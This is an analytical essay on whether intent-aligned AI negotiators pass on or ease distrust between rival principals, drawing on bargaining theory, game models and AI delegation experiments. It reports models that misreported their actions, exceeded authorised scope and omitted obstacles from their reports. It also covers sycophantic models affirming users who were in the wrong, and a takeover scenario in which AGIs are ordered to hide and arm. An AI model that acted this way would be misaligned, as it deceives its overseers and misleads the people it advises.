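# Whether intent-aligned AI inherits or dissolves the distrust between the rivals it serves

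## Intent-aligned AI and the sources of distrust between rivals

An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its principal wants. The principal is the person, company or state the AI acts for. The idea belongs to AI safety research, where the usual worry is that a capable system might pursue its own aims. A different question arises when two principals distrust each other and each has a capable AI that serves it faithfully. The AIs might help the rivals cooperate, or they might inherit the rivals' distrust.

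The question matters most when the rivals would gain from acting together. Suppose a rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside any principal's control, threatens two hostile states or two competing companies. To defend themselves jointly, they might have to share records of what their own AI systems are doing, let each other's inspectors into data centres, and cut off the rogue AI's computing power. Each side would probably delegate much of the negotiating to its own AI. Cooperating would also expose each side to a rival it has reason to fear.

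On one view, intent-aligned AIs dissolve much of this distrust. They can work through far more possible agreements than human diplomats in the same time, open their records and perhaps their own workings to inspection, and bind themselves to act as agreed. Rivals with such assistants would then reach and keep agreements where unaided humans would fail.

On the other view, the distrust survives because a faithful agent pursues whatever its principal wants. If the principal suspects its rival, or minds the rival getting ahead, the agent will guard against that rival and resist its gains. Two such agents negotiating with each other would reproduce the old rivalry, but with more skill.

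### Whose intent

This section uses a narrow definition of alignment. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". His model is a human assistant who tries their hardest to do what H wants. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect and still count as aligned. If the assistant buys apples because they believe H likes them, when H prefers oranges, they are still trying to do what H wants. An aligned AI would also try to find out what H prefers, weighing the importance of the decision against the annoyance to H of being asked.

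Christiano's definition of alignment concerns the assistant's motives, and he says that more knowledge or ability would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Alignment alone therefore gives an AI no more knowledge of a rival's plans than its principal has. If the AI knows more, that is because of its capabilities or its access to information, and anyone who argues that aligned AIs will cooperate well has to specify which of these the argument relies on.

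The definition also names a particular H. In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained "intent alignment" as the AI trying to do what "we" want, and contrasted this with a system that wants paperclips in the long run while humanity wants human flourishing. Using "we" causes no problem in that example, because all of humanity is on one side. But two rivals have no single "we" for the AI to serve, and each system is aligned with one of them.

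An AI that served everybody's good would count the rival's losses alongside its user's, and it might refuse to help one side at the other's expense. An intent-aligned AI does this only if its principal wants it to. If a government wants a favourable treaty, its AI tries to get one, and if the government wants its rival weakened, the AI tries to weaken the rival. Christiano allows that an aligned AI can make moral errors, and his definition of alignment doesn't cover correcting them except where that helps the AI try to do what its principal wants.

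He also concedes that the definition is extremely imprecise, and that "what H wants" is even more problematic than "trying". It is harder still to say what H wants when H is a state, because a president, a legislature and a general staff may want different things from the same negotiation, and it is not obvious whose wishes an intent-aligned AI would follow. Most of the theory of conflict avoids this problem by treating each side as a single actor with a single set of preferences, and the argument below does the same.

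All of this assumes that alignment has succeeded, and present systems do not fully support that assumption. In late September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose its actions, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking back for further instructions. It quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

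A successor followed within two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the November launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. By then, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it with their internet access cut off. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the newsletter author thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

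It is hard to tell from such tests whether a model failed because of its motives or its ability. A model that leaves an obstacle out of its report may have misjudged what the user needed to hear. Either way, a negotiator that exceeds its mandate, or gives its own government an incomplete account of the talks, is not the faithful delegate that both views assume. The case therefore limits what either view can claim about systems now in use, but favours neither. Assuming a faithful delegate is still useful, because if rivals with perfectly faithful AIs would still fail to cooperate, better alignment alone will not make them cooperate.

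### Four sources of distrust

The two views disagree partly because "distrust" can refer to at least four things: private information, commitment problems, uncertainty about the rival's motives, and concern for relative gains. A remedy for one may not address the others.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of private information and commitment problems. Fearon, a political scientist, asks why wars recur even though both sides lose something by fighting, so there ought to be a settlement that both would prefer. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and either can go to war instead. War costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so its expected value to each is 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30. Any division that gives each state more than $30 is therefore better for both than war.

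More generally, let the whole prize be worth 1, let w be the probability that state A would win a war, and let c_A and c_B be the two states' costs of fighting. If neither state likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, both would rather settle on any share for A between w − c_A and w + c_B than fight. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. In the example it runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so the more destructive the war, the more settlements both states prefer to it. We still need to explain why rational states would fail to agree on any of them.

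Private information is one explanation. If each state is certain it would win, each values war at 100 − 20 = $80. No division of $100 can give both that much, so their conflicting expectations leave no bargaining range. Fearon argues that lack of information is only part of the explanation, since the two could in principle tell each other what they know. They fail to do so because each gets a better bargain by appearing stronger or more willing to fight than it is, and each knows this about the other. Private information here means what one side knows about its own strength or aims and has reason to misstate.

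Fearon distinguishes this from two other reasons states may disagree about who would win. Emotion and nationalist rhetoric may bias their leaders, or the world may be so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different forecasts. He regards these as real causes of war but not as fully rational ones. The distinction is useful for AI because a capable assistant could plausibly be less biased than a general staff and better at complicated forecasts, but it would still lack the information the rival is hiding.

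A commitment problem arises when a party cannot make a promise that it will still have reason to keep when the time comes. Fearon's leading case is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still can. Fearon argues that the shift in power, the usual explanation, is not enough to cause war, because the rising state does not want to be attacked while it is weak and has every reason to offer concessions, now and later. But it cannot bind itself to keep making them once it is stronger, and nobody else can hold it to them. The two states can therefore end up at war even though both would prefer the deal.

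*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to states racing to build superintelligent AI. It concludes that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state succeeds, mainly because of the commitment problem. The argument is theoretical and does not measure the risk. But the case fits Fearon's pattern closely, because a state about to build such a system is an extreme case of a rising power, and its promises about what it will do afterwards are correspondingly hard to believe.

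Fearon also accepts a third mechanism, indivisibility, though with less conviction. Some prizes seem impossible to divide, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy, and then no compromise may fall within the bargaining range. But states can compensate each other with money, link one dispute to another, or draw lots. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that cases of indivisibility are really commitment problems, so indivisibility is not a separate explanation. For example, two states could toss a coin for an indivisible prize if they could rely on the loser to accept the result. Indivisibility is therefore not listed here as a fifth source of distrust.

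A state may know exactly how strong its rival is and still not know what the rival would do with an advantage. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) is about this problem. As quoted in Wheeler (2008), Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation, and mistrust as the belief that it prefers exploitation. Trust in this sense is an estimate of the other side's preferences, so a state can trust a rival it dislikes.

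Kydd's problem overlaps with Fearon's first problem, since a rival's motives are also private information. They are still worth separating, because evidence that settles one doubt may not settle the other. In Fearon's example, two states are openly bargaining, each is known to want as large a share as it can get, and the doubt is about strength and resolve. In Kydd's, the doubt is about whether the rival wants to cooperate at all. A full inventory of the rival's data centres would not show what the rival intends to do with them.

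Mistaken estimates of this kind contribute to what international relations theorists call the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave another less safe. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's analysis in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps. This makes some intuitive sense, because a state that cannot see what its rival wrongly believes will struggle to correct that belief.

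States can, however, ease each other's doubts through costly signals, which Kydd (2000) studies in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. These are gestures that a side with bad intentions would find too risky to imitate. A government might send one by opening its own facilities to inspection before its rival has agreed to anything. Kydd's central result is that two trustworthy sides can reassure each other if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation, because otherwise a gesture would not distinguish between them.

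Wheeler thinks this approach leaves something out. He draws on the philosopher Martin Hollis, who holds that trust requires people to be ready to forgo their own advantage, which a consistent egoist never is. Perhaps Hollis is right about what trust means between friends. But the thinner notion suits rivals with intent-aligned AIs better, because such an AI forgoes an advantage only when its principal would want it to, so the other side needs to estimate the principal's preferences.

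Relative gains are how much one side gains compared with its rival. A state may reject a treaty that would make it richer because the treaty would enrich its rival more. It acts as though it subtracts part of its rival's payoff from its own.

This last source differs from the others because it lies in what a principal wants. Private information, commitment problems and uncertainty about motives concern what the two sides believe and what they can promise. In principle, good evidence could correct the beliefs and a reliable enforcer could secure the promises without changing what either side wants. But a principal that minds its rival's gains may not be mistaken about anything. Its preference itself hinders cooperation, and its aligned AI, by definition, tries to give it what it wants.

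### The joint-defence game

A small game illustrates these distinctions. Two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to join a common defence against a rogue system. If both join, the defence works and each receives a payoff of 4. If both abstain, each copes alone and receives 2. If only one joins, the defence is too weak to succeed. The one that joined has used its resources and exposed its systems, and receives 0. The abstainer gets some protection without contributing, and receives 3. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

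| | B joins | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A abstains | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to do so. A does better by joining if it is sure that B will join (4 against 3), and by abstaining if it is sure that B will abstain (2 against 0). The better-known prisoner's dilemma is harsher because each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

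Usually A is sure of neither. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's joining. Joining then has an expected payoff of 4p + 0(1 − p), or 4p. Abstaining has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p). Joining is worth the risk when

4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p),

which simplifies to 3p ≥ 2, and so to p ≥ 2/3. This figure is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's cooperation at which cooperating is worth the risk. At p = 1/2, joining is worth 2 to A and abstaining is worth 2.5, so A abstains. If B is equally unsure of A, B abstains too. Each ends up with 2 when both would have preferred to join and receive 4, although neither has misread the table or wishes the other harm.

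The threshold is the loss from joining alone divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from joining with the rival, both measured against abstaining. In the table, the loss is 2 and the gain is 1, so the threshold is 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. If a guarantee raised the lone joiner's payoff from 0 to 1, the loss would fall to 1 and the threshold to 1/2, and the hesitant rivals of the last paragraph would be just willing to join.

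A willing agreement has to be better overall for both sides, but rivals can fail to reach one that is. In the joint-defence game, both sides know of such an agreement and prefer it, yet at p = 1/2 they do not reach it. This result counts against the view of some practical negotiators that trust is beside the point. E-IR's *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* quotes one of them, the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak, as saying that the real question is whether there is a potential agreement that would be better overall for both sides.

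Kydd's kind of uncertainty arises when A is unsure which game B is playing. Suppose B might be an exploiter, who gets 5 instead of 3 from abstaining while A joins. An exploiter faces a prisoner's dilemma, so it abstains whatever it expects A to do. Let t be the probability A assigns to B being trustworthy, meaning that B has the payoffs in the table. Since an exploiter never joins, p cannot exceed t. If A and B are both trustworthy but each assigns a probability of only 0.6 to the other being trustworthy, p is below 2/3 for both, and both abstain.

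Raising t to 0.9 makes cooperation possible but not certain. A trustworthy B joins only if it thinks A is at least two-thirds likely to join, and B may wonder what A expects B to do. So the rivals could both be fairly confident of each other's good intentions and still stay out because each expects the other to stay out.

An announcement by either side that it will join carries little information. A side that has privately decided to abstain still prefers its rival to join, since it then receives 3 instead of 2, so it has the same reason to announce that it will join as a side that means it. Fearon's incentive to misrepresent is therefore present even in a game where both sides would prefer to cooperate.

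If both sides believed the promise, it would need no enforcement, because each would get 4 by keeping it and only 3 by breaking it. A commitment problem appears if the payoffs can change along the way. If the rogue system is nearly beaten and one side could get 5 by turning the access it has been given against the other, it would gain by breaking its promise. A rival that foresees this will not join in the first place. A promise from an AI does not obviously help if its principal can redirect it at any time.

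Handing the decision to intent-aligned AIs doesn't change the payoffs in the table, because those payoffs are the principals' own. The AIs can still help by giving each side good grounds for a higher p, or by arranging guarantees that reduce what a side would lose by joining alone. If they can do neither and p is 1/2, two perfectly faithful AIs will abstain, as their principals would have.

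## How a faithful agent passes on its principal's distrust

A principal can pass its distrust to its AI through the goals it sets, its beliefs about the rival, its instructions on what to reveal, and its right to approve or veto the result. A faithful AI has to go along with some of these but not all, so it matters which of them the distrust comes through.

### Goals, beliefs, secrets and the veto

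Goals pass to the AI most directly, because a faithful AI has to adopt them even when its principal wants a weaker rival as an end in itself. But many hostile goals are only means to another end. A government may want its rival to have fewer data centres because it expects an attack, and would drop the demand if it stopped expecting one. An AI that serves the government's underlying wish for safety need not treat the demand as fixed.

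How far the AI should question a demand depends on what "wants" means. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, a 2022 forum essay, reproduces the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things an AI might be aligned with, including a person's instructions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, and what they would want if they were rational and informed. An AI that follows instructions to the letter will act on a demand based on a mistake, whereas one that serves informed preferences would question it first.

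An AI can serve its principal faithfully without sharing its beliefs about the rival, just as an accountant can serve a client faithfully without sharing the client's opinion of the tax office. The AI can put the probability that the rival will cooperate at 0.8 when its principal puts it at 0.5, and still be trying to do what the principal wants. In practice the AI may arrive at the lower figure anyway, because much of what it knows about the rival will come from its principal's files, and a suspicious intelligence service tends to collect grounds for suspicion. Better alignment would not correct this fault in the AI's evidence.

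A faithful AI must follow its principal's instructions about disclosure. Suppose A's defences are weak and A tells its AI to keep this quiet. The AI may advise A that admitting the weakness would help the talks, but it may not reveal it to B on its own initiative. The incentive to misrepresent that Fearon describes therefore passes from A to its AI. B knows this, and should give the AI's assurances about as little weight as A's own.

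Because a principal can veto its AI's recommendations, its distrust can affect the outcome even when the AI does not share it. Suppose B is 90% sure that A's AI will recommend joining the common defence, but thinks there is only a 70% chance that A's leaders would approve that recommendation. If A never joins without a recommendation, B's estimate that A will join is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. This is just below the trust threshold of 2/3 in the joint-defence game, so B abstains. A corrigible AI has to accept the veto. A principal could give it up, but one that distrusts its rival is probably the least willing to do so.

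### Conflicting intentions at machine speed

The 2022 essay mainly argues that solving intent alignment would not do enough to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent catastrophe) and might even increase it. Many AIs will serve many people whose intentions conflict, so AIs that faithfully adopt those intentions will have conflicting intentions too. The AIs will also act far too fast for any existing human procedure to settle the conflicts, which are then likely to spiral out of control. An AI can't settle them either, because the people affected have to endorse the process and respect its outcome, and the essay argues that only democratic procedures achieve that.

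The essay therefore recommends work on "societal" alignment, in which AIs adopt shared values that democratic processes determine and regularly update. It adds that solving intent alignment first would make this harder, because people who already had powerful AIs serving them would lose power under societal alignment and so have a reason to obstruct it.

The essay moves too quickly from conflicting intentions to open conflict. Fearon's two states each want more of the $100, yet both prefer any division within the bargaining range to war. AIs that inherit a disagreement will fight only if something stops them from finding such a division or keeping to it. To show that something would, the essay relies mainly on the argument from speed.

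An AI that tries to do what its principal wants will ask before it starts something irreversible, if the principal wants to be asked. But principals may stop wanting this. If rival A's AI waits a day for approval and rival B's AI acts within a second, A may lose whatever the two are contesting. Each side then has a reason to loosen its control, even if both would prefer that neither did. They could agree to keep requiring human approval, but reaching and keeping that agreement would take some trust.

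The point about endorsement is weaker. It counts against an AI that judges between the two sides, but not against two AIs that negotiate a draft for their principals to sign, much as ambassadors do now. The principals' veto is useful here, because a principal that could have refused an agreement is more likely to regard it as its own.

It is also unclear whether societal alignment would help two rival states. The essay relies on democratic and legal institutions that it describes as well developed in the United States, the country it considers most likely to produce AGI. But A and B share no electorate. Even if A's AI adopted values that A's society had chosen democratically, B would still face A's AI. The remedy seems better suited to conflicts within a country.

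One reader of the essay objected that strong intent alignment already includes societal alignment, because every ordinary request comes with an unspoken condition that the AI not disrupt social order. Someone replied that many people do want to disrupt it. The reply seems right for rivals, since a condition that protects A's society need not protect B's.

### Herd's one-shot dilemma

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) describes how such a conflict might begin. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow orders, partly because obedient AGIs seem easier to build than ones with good values of their own, and partly because the people who run AGI projects like power. He also expects progress to be slow enough that no project could easily stop all the others. Such an attempt, called a "pivotal act", would be risky or bloody. If nobody attempts one, AGIs spread, and soon each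 can improve itself. Sooner or later some owner orders its AGI to hide, build up its intelligence and weapons, and take over.

Herd calls this a non-iterated prisoner's dilemma with n players, in which the first to attack probably wins. "Non-iterated" means the game is played once, so nobody can punish an attacker in a later round. The AGIs in this scenario do nothing wrong by the standard of intent alignment. Herd fears that vicious people will order an attack while better people hope for peace.

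Whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. Suppose that peace is worth 4 to each side, victory 5 and defeat 0, and that a surprise attack succeeds with probability s. Attacking a peaceful rival is then worth 5s, which is more than peace only if s is above 0.8. If it is, an adviser who vouches for the rival's good intentions doesn't remove the reason to attack, because attacking is the better choice even against a rival that certainly means no harm. If s is below 0.8, a side has a reason to attack only if it fears being attacked. This is an assurance game, in which better-founded beliefs about the rival can help. If the principal values victory less than peace, then peace is better than attacking a peaceful rival, however likely the attack is to succeed.

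So the main question is how strongly the technology favours the attacker. Herd cites Eli Tyre's more systematic version of the argument, in which the answer depends on whether attackers or the more intelligent side have the advantage, and on whether they can develop their weapons cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds these assumptions very reasonable, but they are guesses about weapons that nobody has built, and Herd presents his scenario as frighteningly likely, not inevitable.

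Herd also concedes that the world could survive with a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments, "but not indefinitely". He compares this to nuclear deterrence, which has held so far with only nine participants. The number of owners and the length of time both matter. If each owner independently has a 1% chance of attacking in any year, five owners have a 95% chance of getting through one year without an attack and about a 37% chance of getting through twenty. A hundred owners have about a 37% chance of getting through a single year. The 1% is invented, and owners who watch and deter one another would not be independent, but the annual risk would have to be very low for the arrangement to last.

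Herd has some hope that the AIs themselves might devise coordination strategies that no human has thought of. He also suggests that a few owners with similar values could act together to stop AGI from spreading. Ideally, the first leaders to talk with a superhuman AGI would see the danger, declare a global moratorium on development, share the benefits widely, and use their AGI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. This plan faces Fearon's commitment problem again, because other governments would have to believe that the enforcer will not exploit its position.

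### Correcting a mistaken suspicion

Even a principal that wants to beat its rival also wants to avoid pointless losses and, above all, its own destruction, and both arguments leave this out. A faithful adviser should therefore tell its principal when a suspicion is mistaken.

In the joint-defence game, joining is worth 4p and abstaining p + 2, where p is the probability that the rival joins. If p is 0.8 but the principal believes it is 0.5, the principal abstains and receives 2.8 on average instead of the 3.2 it would get by joining. An AI that knows the true probability and doesn't tell its principal therefore leaves its principal 0.4 worse off on average.

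The adviser has the same duty when the principal's trust is mistaken. If the principal believes p is 0.8 when it is really 0.5, the principal joins and receives 2 instead of the 2.5 it would have received by abstaining. A faithful adviser should therefore recommend caution. This reply implies only that AIs will make rivals' beliefs more accurate, not that they will make rivals more trusting. If the rival is an exploiter, accurate beliefs will not produce cooperation.

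Distrust can also be self-fulfilling. When two willing rivals stay out only because each expects the other to, A's low estimate of p is correct. An AI that advises only A then has no mistake to correct and should recommend staying out. The outcome would change only if both rivals revised their expectations and each knew the other had. A faithful AI could point this out and suggest an exchange of assurances, but it could not change the outcome by advising A alone.

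### Advisers that take the user's side

The reply also assumes that an AI will tell its principal unwelcome things, which current assistants often fail to do. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy", and several recent studies examine it in personal disputes, where the user's picture of the other party needs correcting.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with other material. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed what the user had done in 51% of these cases on average. Across the whole study, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

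The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, to test how such advice affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a reply that affirmed their conduct or one that agreed with the forum's verdict against them. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with an AI that the researchers had set to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

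After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, the effects were larger, at 43% to 62% for feeling in the right and 21% to 28% for willingness to repair. The content of an AI's advice can therefore shift a person's readiness to make peace, even after one conversation. The experiments compared one kind of reply with another, so they do not show how either would compare with no advice.

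A leader might not notice this. Participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs as equally objective, according to Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?*. Cheng and colleagues found stronger effects among people who thought their adviser was more objective. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, suggests one way the effect might arise. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic AI's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. This would be a serious fault in an adviser on a rival state, who has to consider the rival's perspective to estimate what it will do.

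Models also tend to accept how a user frames a question. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) found that eight models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their answers to open-ended requests for advice, compared with 60% for human answers. A government that asks how to contain its rival has already assumed that the rival needs containing, and an AI that simply answers the question does not challenge that assumption.

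The best stand-in for two rivals with an AI each is a test that presents the same dispute from both sides. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested newer models on 1,000 such pairs. In each pair, one version came from the person the forum had cleared and the other told the story from the at-fault side. The model had to say only whether the narrator was in the wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 43% of pairs through its consumer website and in 82.3% through its developer interface. *When the market asks no price* cites a figure of 48% from the benchmark that Klem and Peters adapted. If governments' AIs behaved like this, each AI could tell its own government that it had done nothing wrong in the same incident.

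Quarrels between friends differ greatly from relations between states, and a government has remedies that most users do not think of, such as instructing one AI to argue the rival's case against another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included a "challenging" AI designed to question users' views and offer counterarguments, so such advisers are possible. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy when the Science study appeared. Comparing the AIs with strangers on Reddit may also make them look worse than they would beside a head of government's usual advisers, who are subordinates with careers to protect.

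Whether a flattering AI counts as faithful depends on which preferences from Gabriel's list it is supposed to serve. It may satisfy the preferences that users reveal when they rate its answers highly and return to it, but fail those they would have if they were informed. The reply about needless losses works only for an AI that serves informed preferences. Market pressure may favour an AI that serves revealed ones, and a suspicious leader might make the same choice as the participants in these experiments.

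### Control and cooperation as separate problems

Two principals may want incompatible things even if both have excellent advisers. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses a model that separates this problem from the problem of whether the agents are faithful. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Each combination of actions gives every agent and principal a payoff, and an agent's payoff can differ from its principal's. Control is how well an agent serves its own principal, and cooperation is how well the agents work together. The model divides each into alignment and capability.

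| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How similar are the agent's preferences to its principal's? | How much of the payoff open to it does the agent obtain? |
| Cooperation | How similar are the agents' preferences to each other's? | How far do the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best average payoff? |

All four measures run from 0 to 1. To measure alignment between a principal and its agent, Sourbut and colleagues first rescale both sets of payoffs, because doubling every payoff or adding the same constant to each doesn't change a player's preferences. Alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the two rescaled sets, so it is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. An equilibrium, in the last cell of the table, is an outcome in which no agent can do better by changing only its own action.

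Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent. Whatever values three of them take, the fourth can be anything between 0 and 1, depending on the game, so better control does not guarantee better cooperation. They also prove that even with perfect control, a game's only equilibrium can result in welfare close to the lowest possible.

A prisoner's dilemma illustrates this second result. Joint cooperation gives each principal 99 and joint defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 100 and a lone cooperator 0. Each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and never makes a mistake. Each defects because that gets its principal 100 instead of 99 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. The principals get 1 each when they could have had 99, a loss of 98% of the payoff range of 0 to 100, and making either agent more faithful would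 not change this.

The model also shows where there is room for improvement. When control is perfect and the agents measure payoffs on the same scale as their principals, the main theorem of Sourbut and colleagues reduces to

shortfall ≤ (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀),

where the shortfall is how far the principals' average payoff falls below the best possible average, CC is the agents' collective capability, w* is the best possible average, and w₀ is the average in the worst equilibrium. In the joint-defence game, w* is 4 and w₀ is 2, the payoff when both abstain. With no collective capability, the principals may lose the full 2. At a CC of 0.5 they lose at most 1, and at a CC of 1 they lose nothing. None of this requires either AI to care less about its own side.

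Conflict of interest sets a different kind of limit. In Fearon's example, war leaves the two states with an expected $30 each, and any peaceful division gives them $50 on average. Each state would ideally receive all $100. Better cooperation between their AIs can raise the average from $30 to $50 but no further, because both principals want the same money and faithful AIs pursue it on their behalf. Sourbut and colleagues show that the gap between what the players would ideally have and the best they can jointly achieve, here $100 and $50 each, shrinks to zero as their preferences become identical.

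Even perfect control and perfect collective capability guarantee only an outcome in which neither principal could do better without the other doing worse. A bargain that gives one side nearly all the gains can meet that condition, and a principal that minds its rival's gains might well reject it.

Sourbut and colleagues also tested the model on random games with about ten outcomes each, varying each of the four measures in turn while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The general pattern held in games with up to a thousand outcomes. A treaty between rivals would have far more possible versions, so capability may matter more there than these experiments suggest.

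The model does not explain where collective capability comes from, and counts it the same way whether agents achieve it through communication, commitments or institutions. A footnote adds that agents in a true prisoner's dilemma can only defect, and that agents with better cooperative abilities would not be in one. The new strategies that Herd hopes for would have to do something similar, perhaps by making preparations for an attack visible or a promise of peace binding, so that attacking first no longer brought an advantage.

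Two of the model's simplifications matter for rivals. Its measures assume full knowledge of everybody's payoffs, so neither side is unsure whether the other is an exploiter. Only the agents act in the model, so the principals can't veto an agreement. Outside the model, two capable AIs could reach the best agreement available and a suspicious principal could still reject it.

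## Experiments with AI delegates

A principal's distrust can reach its AI through goals, beliefs, secrets and the veto, but we can't learn from theory alone how much of it does. In several experiments, people have sent AI delegates to bargain on their behalf, usually over a car, some chips or a few household goods. Other experiments have only models playing against each other, which shows how models behave before any principal has influenced them.

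### People who write their delegate's instructions

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked participants to write instructions for two AI agents, one to buy a used Toyota and one to sell it. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. The agents then negotiated with other participants' agents over several rounds. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal gave them $4,000 to divide. For comparison, other people negotiated for themselves on the same terms.

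All the participants had the same goal, because their bonus depended only on how much of the $4,000 their agents won. Yet the agents' results varied at least as much as those of people bargaining for themselves. If the agents were neutral instruments, their results should have differed only through randomness in the model's output. The participants' own characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although nobody had told the agents about them. Imas and colleagues also converted the instructions into numerical representations called embeddings, which explained 63%.

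In *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, eLLMo, a company that sells simulated buyers, reports further figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The experiment had 299 participants with agents and 304 without. About 35% of deals between people split the surplus equally, compared with about 14% of deals between agents. These figures deserve some caution because the company has an interest in showing that instructions matter. If they are right, the agents relied less on equal splitting, a norm that helps strangers settle quickly.

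The experiment is good evidence that delegates can pick up traits their principals never meant to pass on. A wary minister might write wary instructions without deciding to, and an AI that followed them faithfully would bargain warily. But personality is not the same as distrust, and the participants had no particular reason to fear each other. Some characteristics also had the opposite effect from when people bargained directly, so we can't assume a wary principal always produces a wary delegate.

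Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) seems at first to contradict this result. In December 2025 the company let 69 employees trade their belongings through agents built on its model Claude. Claude first asked each employee what they wanted to buy and sell, at what price, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then traded with $100 each to spend, and the employees could not intervene or approve deals. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

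Some employees asked for a friendly negotiator and others told theirs to lowball. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, the price it fetched or the price a buyer paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this difference was explained by the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews, about $26 more. Employees' asking prices therefore affected the outcome, but how aggressively their agents negotiated seems to have mattered little.

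How much the principals wrote may help explain why the two experiments' results differ. Imas's participants composed a whole strategy and could revise it after each trial. Anthropic's employees talked to Claude for less than ten minutes, and Claude's interview notes became the instructions, which could therefore reflect less of each person's habits of mind. A government would presumably brief its negotiator at length, so Imas's design is probably closer to that case. In either design, the terms a government refuses to concede would probably matter more than an instruction to be tough.

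The model mattered more in the Anthropic market. In two of the four parallel runs, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or by the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. The employees did not notice the difference, and rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4.

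Colleagues selling ping-pong balls lose little if they don't notice that the other side's AI out-negotiated theirs. But a government that knew of this result would have reason to suspect even a deal that looked fair, since it could not trust its own sense of fairness to tell whether the rival's AI had out-negotiated its own. Better delegates could therefore give rivals a new reason for distrust.

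A delegate may also fail because it knows too little about its own principal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each offered a book, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with the employees' own on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. A government that hides its real priorities from its own negotiator for fear of leaks would create the same problem.

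### Deciding in advance

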